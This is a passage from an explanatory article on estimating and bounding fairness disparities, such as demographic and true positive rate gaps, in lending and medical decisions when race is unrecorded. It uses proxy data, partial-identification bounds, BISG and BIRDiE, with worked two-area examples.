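L(α, ŷ) = sum over z of P(Z = z) × max{0, P(A = α | Z = z) + P(Ŷ = ŷ, Y = 1 | Z = z) − 1}

and the closed form is

highest true positive rate of α = H(α, 1) / [H(α, 1) + L(α, 0)]
lowest true positive rate of α = L(α, 1) / [L(α, 1) + H(α, 0)]

As with DD, the lowest possible TPRD is a's lowest rate minus b's highest, and the highest possible TPRD is a's highest rate minus b's lowest.

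A single city can reach each end here too, though this is less obvious because the weights of approved and refused repayers must take extreme values at the same time. Defaulters do not enter the true positive rate, so the auditor can place any remaining members of group a among them until the area's total matches the census. Kallus and colleagues go through the possible cases and show that this can always be done.

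Suppose the outcomes in the two areas are as follows.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 20 |
| Refused, would default | 20 | 40 |

The approval rates and group shares are the same as before. The formulas give these two extremes for the city as a whole.

| | Lowest TPRD | Highest TPRD |
|---|---|---|
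| Group a, approved repayers | 40 | 80 |
| Group a, refused repayers | 30 | 0 |
| Group a's true positive rate | 57% | 100% |
| Group b, approved repayers | 50 | 10 |
| Group b, refused repayers | 0 | 30 |
| Group b's true positive rate | 100% | 25% |
| TPRD | −43 points | +75 points |

The range is 118 points wide, compared with 80 for DD. One group's true positive rate also no longer determines the other's, because the split of repayers between the groups can vary. If group a's rate is 100%, group b's can be anywhere from 25% to 57%.

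The same formulas give false positive rates when Y = 0 replaces Y = 1. Equalized odds depends on the gaps in both true and false positive rates, and each range describes only one gap. With the numbers above, the false positive rate disparity could be as high as 100 points. But in a city where TPRD is at its maximum of 75 points, it can be no more than 33 points, because most of group a's members are repayers. An auditor who combines the worst values from the two ranges may therefore be describing an impossible case.

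### Three or more groups

Suppose a postcode has 50 applicants in group a, 25 in group b and 25 in group c, and the lender approves 25 of them. Group a's approval rate could be 100 percentage points below group b's if every approval went to b, or 100 points below group c's if every approval went to c. It cannot be 100 points below both, because that would require 50 approvals.

The closed form still gives the correct DD range for any one pair of groups. One imagines handing out an area's approvals to group a first and to group b last, with everyone else in between. But a list of such ranges hides the combinations that cannot occur. Kallus and colleagues therefore study the joint set of disparities, which contains every combination that a single assignment of groups could produce. In the postcode above, the joint set is a triangle. Its corners are the three cases in which one group gets all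 the loans:

| All 25 loans go to | DD between a and b | DD between a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | +50 points | +50 points |
| Group b | −100 points | 0 points |
| Group c | 0 points | −100 points |

The separate ranges, −100 to +50 for each pair, would allow a square with more than twice the triangle's area.

With thousands of proxy values nobody can list the corners by hand, but a linear program can find the edges. This is a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves very large ones. The auditor chooses a coefficient ρ for each comparison and solves

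maximise ρ(b) × DD(a, b) + ρ(c) × DD(a, c) over all weights w,
subject to the three conditions on the weights

The program is linear because P(A = α) is known, which makes each approval rate a weighted sum of the w's. Six groups and 1,000 postcodes give 12,000 unknown weights.

Each solution gives a straight line that the joint set touches but does not cross. In the postcode example, setting both coefficients to −1 gives a maximum of 100, so the two disparities cannot add up to less than −100 points, whereas their separate ranges would allow −200. Repeating the calculation for many choices of coefficients surrounds the set with lines. Kallus and colleagues recommend reporting the region inside these lines, which contains the whole set. Joining up the solutions instead gives a smaller region, which can leave out possible disparities if the auditor has tried too few choices of coefficients.

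*Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data via Optimal Transport* (Fan, Pass and Shi, 2025) connects such calculations to optimal transport, the well-studied problem of finding the pairing of two distributions that minimizes a chosen penalty. Here, group labels are paired with decisions. Fan, Pass and Shi show that for a special class of problems, the set of possible values is convex, so it has no dents or holes, and that solving a transport problem gives its boundary in any chosen direction. Their examples include two measures of algorithmic fairness.

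True positive rates do not fit into a single linear program, because each group's rate has its own unknown denominator. The auditor can guess the denominators. If the guess is that 40 of the city's repayers belong to group a, 50 to group b and 30 to group c, then each true positive rate is an unknown count divided by a fixed number, and the problem is linear again. Kallus and colleagues solve one linear program for each guess on a fine grid and keep the best result. They base this method on a change of variables that Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1962 for maximising ratios.

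The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of groups. If an auditor divides the repayers in steps of 1%, there are about 5,000 ways to share them among three groups and about 97 million among six, before discarding guesses inconsistent with the data. The joint set for true positive rates can also have dents, which the surrounding lines cut across. The reported region then contains every possible combination of disparities but may include some impossible ones.

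### Adding a smoothness assumption

So far the weights at one proxy value have had no bearing on those at another. The bounds allow group a to make up all of the approved applicants who earn $50,000 and hardly any of those who earn $51,000, provided each income level's total comes out right. Most auditors would consider that implausible. A smoothness assumption limits such jumps:

|w(α | ŷ, z) − w(α | ŷ, z′)| ≤ d(z, z′), for every group, every decision and every pair of proxy values

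Here d(z, z′) is a distance that the auditor chooses, small for similar proxy values and large for dissimilar ones. In words, among people who received the same decision, the group mix must not change faster than d allows as the proxy changes. For TPRD, the same condition applies among people with the same decision and the same outcome.

Each line with an absolute value is equivalent to two linear inequalities, one for each sign, so the auditor can add these to the linear program for DD. The closed form no longer applies, even with two groups, because choosing weights in one place now restricts the choices elsewhere.

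The two-area city shows how much can depend on d. Area 1 and area 2 are the only pair of proxy values, so d is a single number.

| Largest allowed difference in group mix between the areas | Range of DD |
|---|---|
| No limit | −10 to +70 points |
| 0.60 | +18 to +70 points |
| 0.50 | +48 to +70 points |
| 0.45 | +63 points only |
| Below 0.45 | no possible value |

In the last row, the data refute the assumption. Group a makes up 80% of area 1 and 20% of area 2, so no assignment of groups can keep the two areas' mixes less than 0.45 apart among both the approved and the refused. The linear program then has no solution, which is how the auditor knows that the assumption is false.

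The program can find a solution even when the assumption is false. Suppose the real city is the one with a 30-point disparity. Group a makes up 86% of the approved in area 1 and 25% in area 2, a difference of 0.61, so the assumed limit of 0.50 is wrong. The program still finds weights that satisfy the limit, and the auditor reports a disparity of at least 48 points, with nothing in either dataset to reveal the error.

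The choice of the smoothness limit d needs support from outside the data. In a study of mortgage lending with income as the proxy, Kallus and colleagues used the smallest d for which the program still had a solution. This shows the most that smoothness could tighten the bounds, but it is a poor default for an audit because the smallest feasible limit is also the most likely to exclude the truth. The smoothness assumption is easier to defend for income than for postcodes, because income has a natural scale, whereas a single road can separate two neighbourhoods with very different populations.

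### Other information that narrows the range

An auditor may have a view about the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Elzayn and colleagues show how two such judgements can narrow the range for DD. If group a does at least as well as group b on average within areas, DD in the two-area city is at least 18 points, and the range becomes +18 to +70. If members of the same group also do at least as well where group a is more common as where it is less common, the upper end falls to 50 points.

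Elzayn and colleagues made a related assumption about Covid-19 vaccination in US counties, that the association within counties has the same sign as the association between counties. This narrowed the range for the vaccination gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 67% and excluded a gap of zero. They supported the assumption with about one million health records that they had linked to voter registrations. A lender without data on race can't check the assumption this way, and a regulator who suspects discrimination could hardly start by assuming its direction.

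Some lenders have a few answers to a voluntary question about race, but people who answer may differ from those who do not. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, derives the tightest bounds that combine known population totals with partial records, without assuming anything about who appears in those records. Adding partial records can never widen the range, but it does not always narrow it.

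In the two-area city, we can set aside the applicants who stated their group and bound the rest. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants in area 1 state their group. Of these, 18 belong to group a, with 15 approved, and 12 belong to group b, with 8 approved. The other 70 applicants include 62 members of group a and 47 approvals, so between 39 and 47 of them are approved members of group a. Adding the 15 already known gives 54 to 62 for the area, compared with the original bounds of 50 to 70. The citywide range for DD shrinks from between −10 and +70 points to between −2 and +54. This holds no matter how unrepresentative the 30 people are, as long as their answers are accurate and the census shares match those of the lender's applicants.

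## How wide is the range in real data, and what does sampling error add?

Kallus and colleagues calculated the range of possible disparities in two datasets, one on mortgages and one on drug doses. Both datasets include race, so the researchers could compare the range with the true disparity. The mortgage ranges were too wide to show which group had the advantage, but some of the drug-dose ranges were narrow enough to show it.

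### Mortgage applications

The first study used public US mortgage records from 2011 and 2012. Kallus and colleagues kept white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used a random 0.1% of these records (14,903 applications) as the main dataset and the full set of about 15 million as the auxiliary dataset. The records do not show who later defaulted, so the study covers only demographic disparity (DD).

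The proxies were county, annual income, or both. The records did not include surnames, so the study could not test BISG itself. A surname combined with a neighbourhood predicts race better than a county does, so BISG would probably give narrower ranges, but the study does not show how much narrower.

For each racial group, the researchers compared the approval rate with that of the other two groups combined. They plotted the ranges as bars without listing the endpoints. All the ranges were fairly wide and contained the true disparity, and all the 95% confidence intervals around them included zero. The width is the useful finding, because the ranges had to contain the true disparity, apart from sampling error. The auxiliary dataset was the population from which the main sample came, so the group shares were correct.

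To see why the range can be so wide, suppose 10% of a county's applicants are Black and lenders refuse 20% of all applications. Refusals and approvals each outnumber Black applicants, so the Black approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The approval rate for other applicants minus the rate for Black applicants could then be anywhere from −22 to +89 percentage points. In the real data, none of the proxies helped much in predicting approval. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the range.

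Income alone gave the widest range. Kallus and colleagues narrowed it with the strictest smoothness limit the data allowed. The white approval rate then had to be higher than or roughly equal to the Black rate, but the size of the gap remained unclear. The gap between white and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants could still favor either group.

### Warfarin doses

The second study used records of 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose varies greatly between patients, and a wrong one can do serious harm. Doctors had found each patient's right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Kallus and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict that dose and recommended a high dose whenever the prediction exceeded 35 mg a week. True positive rate disparity (TPRD) here compares groups' chances of a high-dose recommendation among patients who need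 one.

A random half of the patients formed the main dataset, and the other half formed the auxiliary dataset. The proxies were variants of two genes, current medications, or both. The two genes help predict the right dose and are closely related to race. An earlier study of warfarin dosing had recommended using patients' race to fill in missing genetic results.

| Comparison of true positive rates | Genetic factors only | Genetic factors and medications |
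|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and the rest | lower for Asian patients | lower for Asian patients |
| Black patients and the rest | unclear | higher for Black patients |
| White patients and the rest | unclear | much narrower range |
| White and Asian patients | higher for white patients | higher for white patients, by a clear margin |
| White and Black patients | unclear | unclear |

The genetic proxy worked well because it predicted both race and the algorithm's recommendations, which relied partly on the same genes. An auditor looking for better proxies should consider variables that drive the decisions as well as variables that predict group membership. But a proxy must appear in both datasets. Credit scores, for example, might predict a lender's decisions very well, but censuses don't record them.

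Ramineni and colleagues give another example in which the proxy is an input to the classifier. Using the UCI Adult data, they trained a classifier to predict high incomes from capital gains and marital status, and the auxiliary dataset linked marital status to sex. They calculated the possible values of disparate impact, the rate of positive predictions for women divided by the rate for men. All were below 0.8, the level below which US employment guidance treats a ratio as a possible sign of discrimination. This classifier used only two yes-or-no features, one of which was the proxy. A model with many more features would usually have a wider range of possible values.

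### A confidence interval for the range

The bound formulas use approval rates and group shares that an auditor has to estimate, so the ends of the range are also estimates. Suppose the lender in the two-area city has 500 applicants from each area, and the census shares are exact. The ends of the DD range are then the difference between the areas' approval rates, plus or minus 40 points. That difference is 30 points, so the range is −10 to +70. The difference has a standard error of 3 points, and a 95% confidence interval moves each end outwards by 1.96 standard errors, to −16 and +76. With 25,000 applicants from each area, the interval would be about −11 to +71.

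Sampling error is harder to handle when the proxy has thousands of values with few applicants each, because putting the observed rates straight into the formulas makes the estimated range too narrow. In an extreme case, there are thousands of postcodes, each 40% group b, and the lender approves half of the applicants from each postcode in the long run, but the data contain only one applicant per postcode. The observed approval rate in every postcode is therefore 0% or 100%, and at either rate the formulas must give both groups in that postcode the same approval rate. The estimated range shrinks to a single value, a disparity of about zero, when the true range runs from −83 to +83 percentage points.

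For two groups, Kallus and colleagues deal with this as follows:

1. Split each dataset at random into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit two models to the rest. One predicts decisions from the proxies in the main dataset, and the other predicts group membership from the proxies in the auxiliary dataset.
3. Calculate the ends of the range for the part set aside, using the models' predictions. Then add correction terms, which measure how far the predictions differ on average from the actual decisions and groups in that part.
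4. Repeat this for every part, average the results, and move each end outwards by 1.96 standard errors.

With the correction terms, the models only determine which limit applies at each proxy value. For instance, the lower limit on group a's approvals is above zero in area 1, where the group's share and the approval rate add up to more than 100%, but it is zero in area 2. The values of the limits then effectively come from the actual decisions and groups in the part of the data set aside. Using the wrong limit makes the range too wide on average, which is safer than making it too narrow.

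The models can therefore be fairly crude. In typical cases, their errors need to shrink only a little faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. The error of a simple average shrinks faster, at one over the square root, so auditors can use flexible methods that learn more slowly, such as random forests and neural networks.

The theory also requires a margin condition, under which few people may have proxy values close to a point where the formula switches from one limit to the other. A postcode that is 60% group a and has a 40% approval rate is exactly at a switching point because the two figures add up to 100%. Estimating the approval rate slightly too high raises the lower limit above zero, but estimating it slightly too low leaves the limit at zero, so the errors no longer balance and the usual formula for a confidence interval becomes unreliable. Formally, the share of people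 within a distance t of a switching point must be at most a constant times some positive power of t. Values exactly at a switching point are not a concern when the proxies include a continuous variable such as income, but when the proxy is county, one large county near a switching point could make the interval unreliable.

In large samples, the interval contains the entire range with probability at least 95%, so it contains the true disparity at least as often. Kallus and colleagues also derive a more complicated version whose coverage is exactly 95%. They do not provide confidence intervals for several disparities jointly or for ranges that use a smoothness assumption.

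In the mortgage study, sampling error added little to the width of the ranges. It would add more for an actual lender. A lender with 14,903 applications across the country would have about five per county, whereas the researchers estimated each county's approval rate from all 15 million records. They also treated each county's racial mix as exactly known, which is reasonable when the auxiliary dataset is a full count.

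They did not split the samples in either study because they considered their models simple enough. This is more questionable for warfarin. Each half of the warfarin data contained about 2,450 patients, and some combinations of genes and medications may have occurred in only a handful of them. Part of the gain from combining the two proxies could then be the same false narrowing seen in the postcodes with one applicant each.

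### When the datasets describe different populations

Neither study tested a mismatch between populations, because each took both of its datasets from the same set of records. A real audit often combines a census of residents with a file of applicants. The bounds remain valid as long as P(A | Z) is the same in both populations, but the auditor must adjust the calculation if the proxies are distributed differently.

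Suppose the lender in the two-area city gets 90% of its applicants from area 1. Group a makes up half of the city's residents but 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the applicants. The formulas require group a's share of applicants, which puts DD between −24 and +80 points. An auditor who instead used the 50% from the census would calculate a maximum possible approval rate of 130% for group a. The correction terms in the confidence interval need a similar adjustment, because they assume that the proxies have the same distribution in both samples.

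The range can miss the true value if the group mix differs between the two datasets, as it may when the census is old or one group is less likely to apply. In the version of the two-area city where area 1 is 98% group a and area 2 is 2% group a, the range was +26 to +34 points. Suppose only 90% of the applicants from area 1 belong to group a, and the lender's decisions are as follows.

| | Group a approved | Group b approved |
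|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 60 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Area 2 | 1 of 2 | 39 of 98 |
| Overall | 66% | 45% |

The true disparity is 21 points, which is outside the reported range.

Better proxies narrow the range, so a smaller error in the group shares can push the true value outside it. An auditor can test the effect of such errors by repeating the calculation with other plausible shares. In the example, using the correct 90% for area 1 changes the range to +19 to +43 points. The auditor may need to allow for large errors, as the CFPB's 20% overestimate of Black mortgage applicants suggests.

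Ramineni and colleagues simulated 1,000 random populations, each with its own classifier. Each population had three yes-or-no variables, which correspond to savings, occupation and ethnicity in their bank example. They audited each classifier with 25 pairs of partial datasets, 24 of them mismatched. The range contained the true value in all 25,000 audits. For DD it was 57 points wide on average, and the width hardly changed as the mismatch grew.

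The perfect score is weak evidence for cases such as old censuses or self-selected applicants, where the ethnic mix within each occupation may be wrong. The researchers measured mismatch by how much the distribution of occupation, the shared variable, differed between the two datasets. Such a difference does no harm as long as the ethnic mix within each occupation is correct and savings vary within each occupation as they do in the population.

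### Is the average of the possible values a good estimate?

Ramineni and colleagues also used their simulations to test a single estimate, the average over all the joint distributions that fit the data. Its mean error for DD was −0.002 (±0.151). The errors averaged close to zero, but an error of about 15 percentage points was common in a single audit.

A mean error near zero is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Swapping the names of the two groups in any simulated population reverses the sign of both the disparity and the error. If the simulation generates both groups the same way, the errors therefore cancel on average. An auditor who always reported a disparity of zero would also have a mean error near zero. The spread of 15 points matters more to someone auditing one lender.

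The average also depends on how one weights the possibilities. Ramineni and colleagues checked up to 10,000 evenly spaced combinations of two free quantities, and on average about 5,950 satisfied the constraints. The same approach in the two-area city gives equal weight to every possible number of approved group a members, from 50 to 70 in area 1 and from 0 to 20 in area 2. The average DD is then 30 points, the midpoint of the range.

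Another auditor might give equal weight to every way of assigning group labels to individual applicants. There are far more ways to place 56 members of group a among the 70 approved applicants in area 1 than to place 70. Under this rule, the averages are 56 approved members of group a in area 1 and 8 in area 2, which gives a DD of 18 points. The two auditors have the same data and consider the same possible cities, but their estimates differ by 12 points.

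The simulations may also have favoured the grid. Ramineni and colleagues drew the true populations from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1. In its simplest form, it makes every joint distribution equally likely, and an evenly spaced grid also weights them equally. If the researchers used that form, the simulated populations matched the grid's weighting. Real lenders' decisions do not come from such a draw, so an auditor who reports the average should state the weighting and give the full range beside it.

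### Bounds from published totals

Sometimes an outside auditor has only totals for each group and no individual records. *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics* (Sabato and Yom-Tov, 2026) shows what an auditor can prove from such totals. In one example, where the protected attribute is state of residence, a health insurer publishes how many people in each US state it classifies as at risk of diabetes, and government agencies publish how many have the disease. The auditor can then compute DD by subtraction, but equalized odds is harder to check, because the auditor cannot tell from the totals whether the people the insurer flagged are the ones with diabetes. The method needs decision rates by group, so it does not help with race when the lender has no race data.

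Each group supplies one equation:

share flagged = FPR × (1 − share truly positive) + TPR × share truly positive

Under equalized odds, the false and true positive rates (FPR and TPR) are the same in every group. Sabato and Yom-Tov give an example with two regions of equal size. In the first, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier flags 50%. In the second, both figures are 70%. A fair classifier can match these totals only if its FPR is 35% and its TPR is 85%, so it is wrong about 25% of people. Without the fairness requirement, the error rate could be as low as 10%. If the company shows that its classifier is right 90% of the time, the auditor can conclude that the classifier violates equalized odds.

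Data from a third region can prove that a classifier is unfair without any information about its accuracy. If half of the people in that region are truly positive, a classifier with those two rates would flag 0.35 × 50% + 0.85 × 50% = 60% of the region's people. If the published figure is 40%, no fair classifier fits the data from all three regions.

Sabato and Yom-Tov define a classifier's unfairness as the smallest share of the population whose predictions must depart from baseline error rates common to all groups. Their algorithm finds the lowest unfairness consistent with the totals. It can also combine unfairness with the error rate to show how accurate a classifier could be at a given level of unfairness.

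Researchers tested the lower bound on about 1.1 million records from the 1990 US census, treating the state where each person worked as the protected attribute. They trained over 800 classifiers to predict one census answer from the others, calculated each classifier's true unfairness from individual records, and compared it with the bound calculated from state totals. The median bound was 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. If a linear classifier treats 10% of people differently from the baseline, someone with only the state totals could typically prove that it does so for at least about 5%.

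The bound tends to be weaker when there are only two groups. For a classifier that predicted reoffending among Black and white defendants in Florida, the true unfairness was 10.44% and the bound was 3.34%. Two groups give only two equations for the two unknown rates, so a perfectly fair classifier can often match the totals exactly, which makes the bound zero.

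## Which assumptions turn the range into one number, and how do they fail?

The range of possible disparities is often too wide to show which group a lender favours, so auditors commonly add an assumption that reduces it to one number. That number depends heavily on the assumption. In the two-area city, where demographic disparity (DD) could be anything from −10 to +70 percentage points, three published methods give 18, 30 and 50 points.

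### Conditional independence

The conditional independence assumption is that, among people with the same proxy values, decisions are unrelated to the protected attribute. For every group α and proxy value z,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = α, Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z)

If the proxies are surname and postcode, Black and white applicants named Smith from the same postcode must be equally likely to get a loan. The groups' overall approval rates can still differ, as they did for the lender that looked only at postcodes.

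Under conditional independence, the share of people at each proxy value who belong to group α and also have a loan is the product P(A = α | Z = z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z), and the group's approval rate follows:

weighted rate of α = [ sum over z of P(Z = z) × P(A = α | Z = z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) ] / P(A = α)

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, call this the weighted estimator. To use it, an auditor gives each applicant a probability of belonging to group α, adds up the probabilities of the approved applicants, and divides by the sum over all applicants. In the two-area city, the calculation is

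group a: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%
group b: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

so DD is 18 points. If the assumption also covers true outcomes, the same weighting gives a true positive rate disparity (TPRD). With the repayment figures used earlier for this city, the true positive rates are 82% for group a and 67% for group b. The gap of 15 points lies inside a possible range of −43 to +75.

The assumption is easiest to defend when the proxies include everything that influenced the decision. Chen and colleagues note that it then holds automatically for an algorithm, because people with identical inputs get identical decisions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a manager who screens job applications on paper. The assumption is defensible there if the race probabilities use all the information the manager sees.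 It is harder to defend in lending, because a credit model uses income, debts and credit history, and the auditor would need a table of race by all of these. With only surname and postcode as proxies, the assumption fails if, for example, white applicants have better credit histories than their Black neighbours.

### The error in the weighted estimate

At each proxy value, the weighted estimator replaces the true share of people who are in group α and have a loan with the product of two separate shares. The difference between them is the covariance of group membership and approval:

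Cov(z) = P(A = α, Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) − P(A = α | Z = z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z)

Averaging over proxy values and dividing by the group's share of the population gives the error that remains however large the sample is:

weighted rate of α − true rate of α = −[ sum over z of P(Z = z) × Cov(z) ] / P(A = α)

Chen and colleagues proved this result. With two groups, the covariance for group a can also be written as

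Cov(z) = P(A = a | Z = z) × P(A = b | Z = z) × (a's approval rate at z − b's approval rate at z)

The sign of the error therefore depends on how the two groups fare among people with the same proxy values. The two earlier versions of the two-area city produce identical datasets, but their errors have opposite signs.

| | City with a disparity | City with no disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Group a's lead over group b in area 1 | +25 points | −25 points |
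| Group a's lead over group b in area 2 | +12.5 points | −31 points |
| Average covariance for group a | +0.03 | −0.045 |
| Error in group a's rate | −6 points | +9 points |
| Error in group b's rate | +6 points | −9 points |
| True DD | 30 points | 0 points |
| Weighted estimate of DD | 18 points | 18 points |

In the city with a disparity, the lender favours group a within both areas. Weighting splits each area's approvals between the two groups in proportion to their numbers, so it counts some of group a's loans as group b's and understates the gap. In the city with no disparity, the lender favours group b within both areas, so weighting overstates the gap.

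When group a does at least as well as group b within areas, weighting never overstates the gap between them. Elzayn and colleagues assumed a direction for the within-area difference, so they could treat 18 points as a lower limit on the gap.

### Assigning each person the likeliest group

Many audits use labels instead of probabilities. The threshold method puts people in a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and drops everyone else. It then compares approval rates by label. With a 50% cut-off in the two-area city, everyone in area 1 counts as group a and everyone in area 2 as group b, so the estimate is 70% − 40% = 30 points.

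The estimate is right for the city with a 30-point disparity, but only by luck. The method wrongly adds 20 members of group b from area 1 to group a and leaves out 20 members of group a from area 2. The lender approved half of each set, so the swap does not change group a's approval rate. In the city with no disparity, the lender approved 90% of the people wrongly added to group a and 15% of those left out, so the estimated disparity is 30 points too high.

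An example from Chen and colleagues shows how segregation inflates the threshold method's estimate. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true disparity is 40 points, but the threshold method gives 100 because it labels every approved applicant as group a and every refused applicant as group b. Weighting gives the correct 40 points because everyone in a neighbourhood receives the same decision.

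Chen and colleagues compared the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. The threshold method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, a pattern that makes weighting underestimate the gap.

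The threshold method's result also depended on the cut-off. Raising it from 50% to 90% left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%, and tended to increase the overstatement. The Black and Hispanic applicants who still had a correct label lived in the most segregated tracts, where approval rates were lower. A low cut-off gave smaller errors because two biases happened to offset each other, so the same cut-off might do badly elsewhere. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the method could err in either direction.

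Earlier tests of BISG, which uses surnames as well as location, had also found overestimates. In *Fair Lending*, Baines and Courchane (2014) studied the CFPB's methods for car loans on behalf of the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade association. They checked BISG against mortgage records with known race, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA study disputes bureau's indirect auto finance methodology*. They also applied it to about 8.2 million car loans to measure racial differences in what dealers earn from arranging a loan, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *AFSA vehicle sales finance study finds significant flaws in CFPB disparate impact* (2014). AFSA's summary of the study, also titled *Fair Lending*, reports that errors in the proxies probably led to overstated disparities.

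The sponsor had an interest in that conclusion, but other research supports it when each person is assigned a single race. Kallus and colleagues report that Yan Zhang's 2016 study of mortgage data also found that imputed race tends to overstate disparities. This doesn't hold for every use of BISG, because using the same probabilities as weights can understate disparities.

### BIRDiE: using surnames to separate the groups

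McCartan and colleagues developed a method that allows race to affect decisions directly. It is called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). Its main assumption is that surnames have no further bearing on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. For a lender's decision, with race r, place g and surname s,

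P(Ŷ = 1 | r, g, s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | r, g)

Within one neighbourhood, for example, conditional independence requires Black and white voters named Smith to be equally likely to register as Democrats. BIRDiE instead requires white voters named Smith and white voters named Thomas there to be equally likely to do so, which is much more believable. But BIRDiE rules out discrimination based on names, which conditional independence permits.

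The law of total probability turns the assumption into a set of equations. For each surname in a place,

P(Ŷ = 1 | s, g) = sum over races r of P(Ŷ = 1 | r, g) × P(r | s, g)

The lender's files give the approval rate on the left, and BISG gives the race probabilities at the end. The only unknowns are the racial groups' approval rates in that place. There is one equation for each surname and one unknown for each race, so thousands of surnames give far more equations than unknowns.

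Suppose a neighbourhood has only two surnames.

| | Surname 1 | Surname 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Share in group a | 90% | 30% |
| Share approved | 68% | 56% |

The equations are

0.9 × (rate of a) + 0.1 × (rate of b) = 0.68
0.3 × (rate of a) + 0.7 × (rate of b) = 0.56

and the only solution is 70% for group a and 50% for group b, a disparity of 20 points. Weighting the same data gives 65% and 57.5%, a disparity of 7.5 points. Labelling everyone with their likeliest group gives 68% and 56%, or 12 points. If both surnames had the same group mix, the equations would have no unique solution.

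The 12-point estimate follows from a formula that Chasalow and colleagues derived under BIRDiE's assumption. Within one place, using labels shrinks the estimated disparity by a fraction equal to the sum of the two labels' error rates. Here 10% of the people labelled a and 30% of those labelled b have the wrong label, so the estimate is 40% smaller than the true 20 points, even though the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Across places, segregation can increase the estimate, which is why labels overstated the mortgage gaps.

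Solving the equations by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered data, can give impossible answers such as an approval rate above 100%. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. For large datasets, the calculation alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each group's approval rate, using people's current race probabilities as weights.
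2. Update each person's race probabilities with Bayes' theorem, using those rates and the decision that the person received.

The process starts from the BISG probabilities and updates them until they converge. In the example, BISG gives both an approved and a refused applicant with surname 1 a 90% probability of belonging to group a. The process raises this to 93% for the approved applicant and lowers it to 84% for the refused one. Weighting by the updated probabilities reproduces the 20-point disparity.

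An analyst can estimate separate rates for every place, but some places may have few people from a given group. A compromise is to pull the estimates for those places towards an overall average. To estimate TPRD, the analyst can combine the decision and the true outcome into one variable with four possible values. Surname must then be unrelated to this combined variable.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random sample of one million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. They estimated how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than white voters do.

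| | Gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Recorded race | 54.6 points |
| Weighting | 24.1 points |
| Likeliest group | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each place | 47.9 points |
| BIRDiE, with small places pulled towards the average | 48.5 points |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the error in the weighted estimate. Sampling error is negligible with a million voters, so the remaining 6 points of error must come mainly from failures of the model or its assumptions. The test concerned a very large gap in political behaviour, so it does not show how accurate BIRDiE would be for a lender whose true gap is only a few points.

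McCartan and colleagues say their assumptions can't be tested with the observed data, but the data can still contradict them because there are more equations than unknowns. In the example, if the assumption and the race probabilities are right, the lender approves 60% of people with a third surname that the two groups share equally. An approval rate of 75% would mean that the assumption or the probabilities were wrong. A rate of 60% would not prove them right, because a lender that ignored race and approved 68%, 60% and 56% of people with the three surnames would produce the same data with a much smaller disparity.

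Broad racial categories are one likely source of failure. The census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent as Asian, but their surnames and economic circumstances differ, so among Asian applicants a surname such as Gupta may predict approval even if nobody at the lender looks at names. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin, allowing outcomes to vary with origin, and checking whether the estimate changes much.

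### A regression for credit approval

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025), from the company Stratyfy, presents estimators that are related to BIRDiE but simpler. Two of them need no Bayesian model. One is an ordinary least-squares regression of approvals on the race probabilities, with no constant term, and each group's coefficient is its estimated approval rate. The other finds the rates that make the observed approvals most likely.

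Both estimators need accurate race probabilities that vary enough between people to separate the groups. They also require approval to be unrelated to all the proxies among people of the same race. BISG uses both surname and residence as proxies, so Black applicants, for example, must have the same chance of approval in every neighbourhood. BIRDiE can allow that chance to vary.

In the two-area city, the regression solves

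0.8 × (rate of a) + 0.2 × (rate of b) = 0.7
0.2 × (rate of a) + 0.8 × (rate of b) = 0.4

and gives 80% for group a and 30% for group b, a disparity of 50 points. This is the constancy assumption that Goodman analysed for voting in 1953. In the version of the city with a 30-point disparity, the assumption is false, because the lender approves 75% of group a in area 1 and 50% in area 2. The regression attributes the whole difference between the areas to group membership and overstates the disparity by 20 points.

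Fisher and colleagues simulated this kind of failure by making approval depend on place as well as race. An effect of roughly 30 percentage points in one of five areas was enough to make the regression less accurate than weighting or labels. They suggest using surnames without location, so that place can affect approval without breaking the assumption. But surnames alone separate the groups less well, and the resulting estimates varied more.

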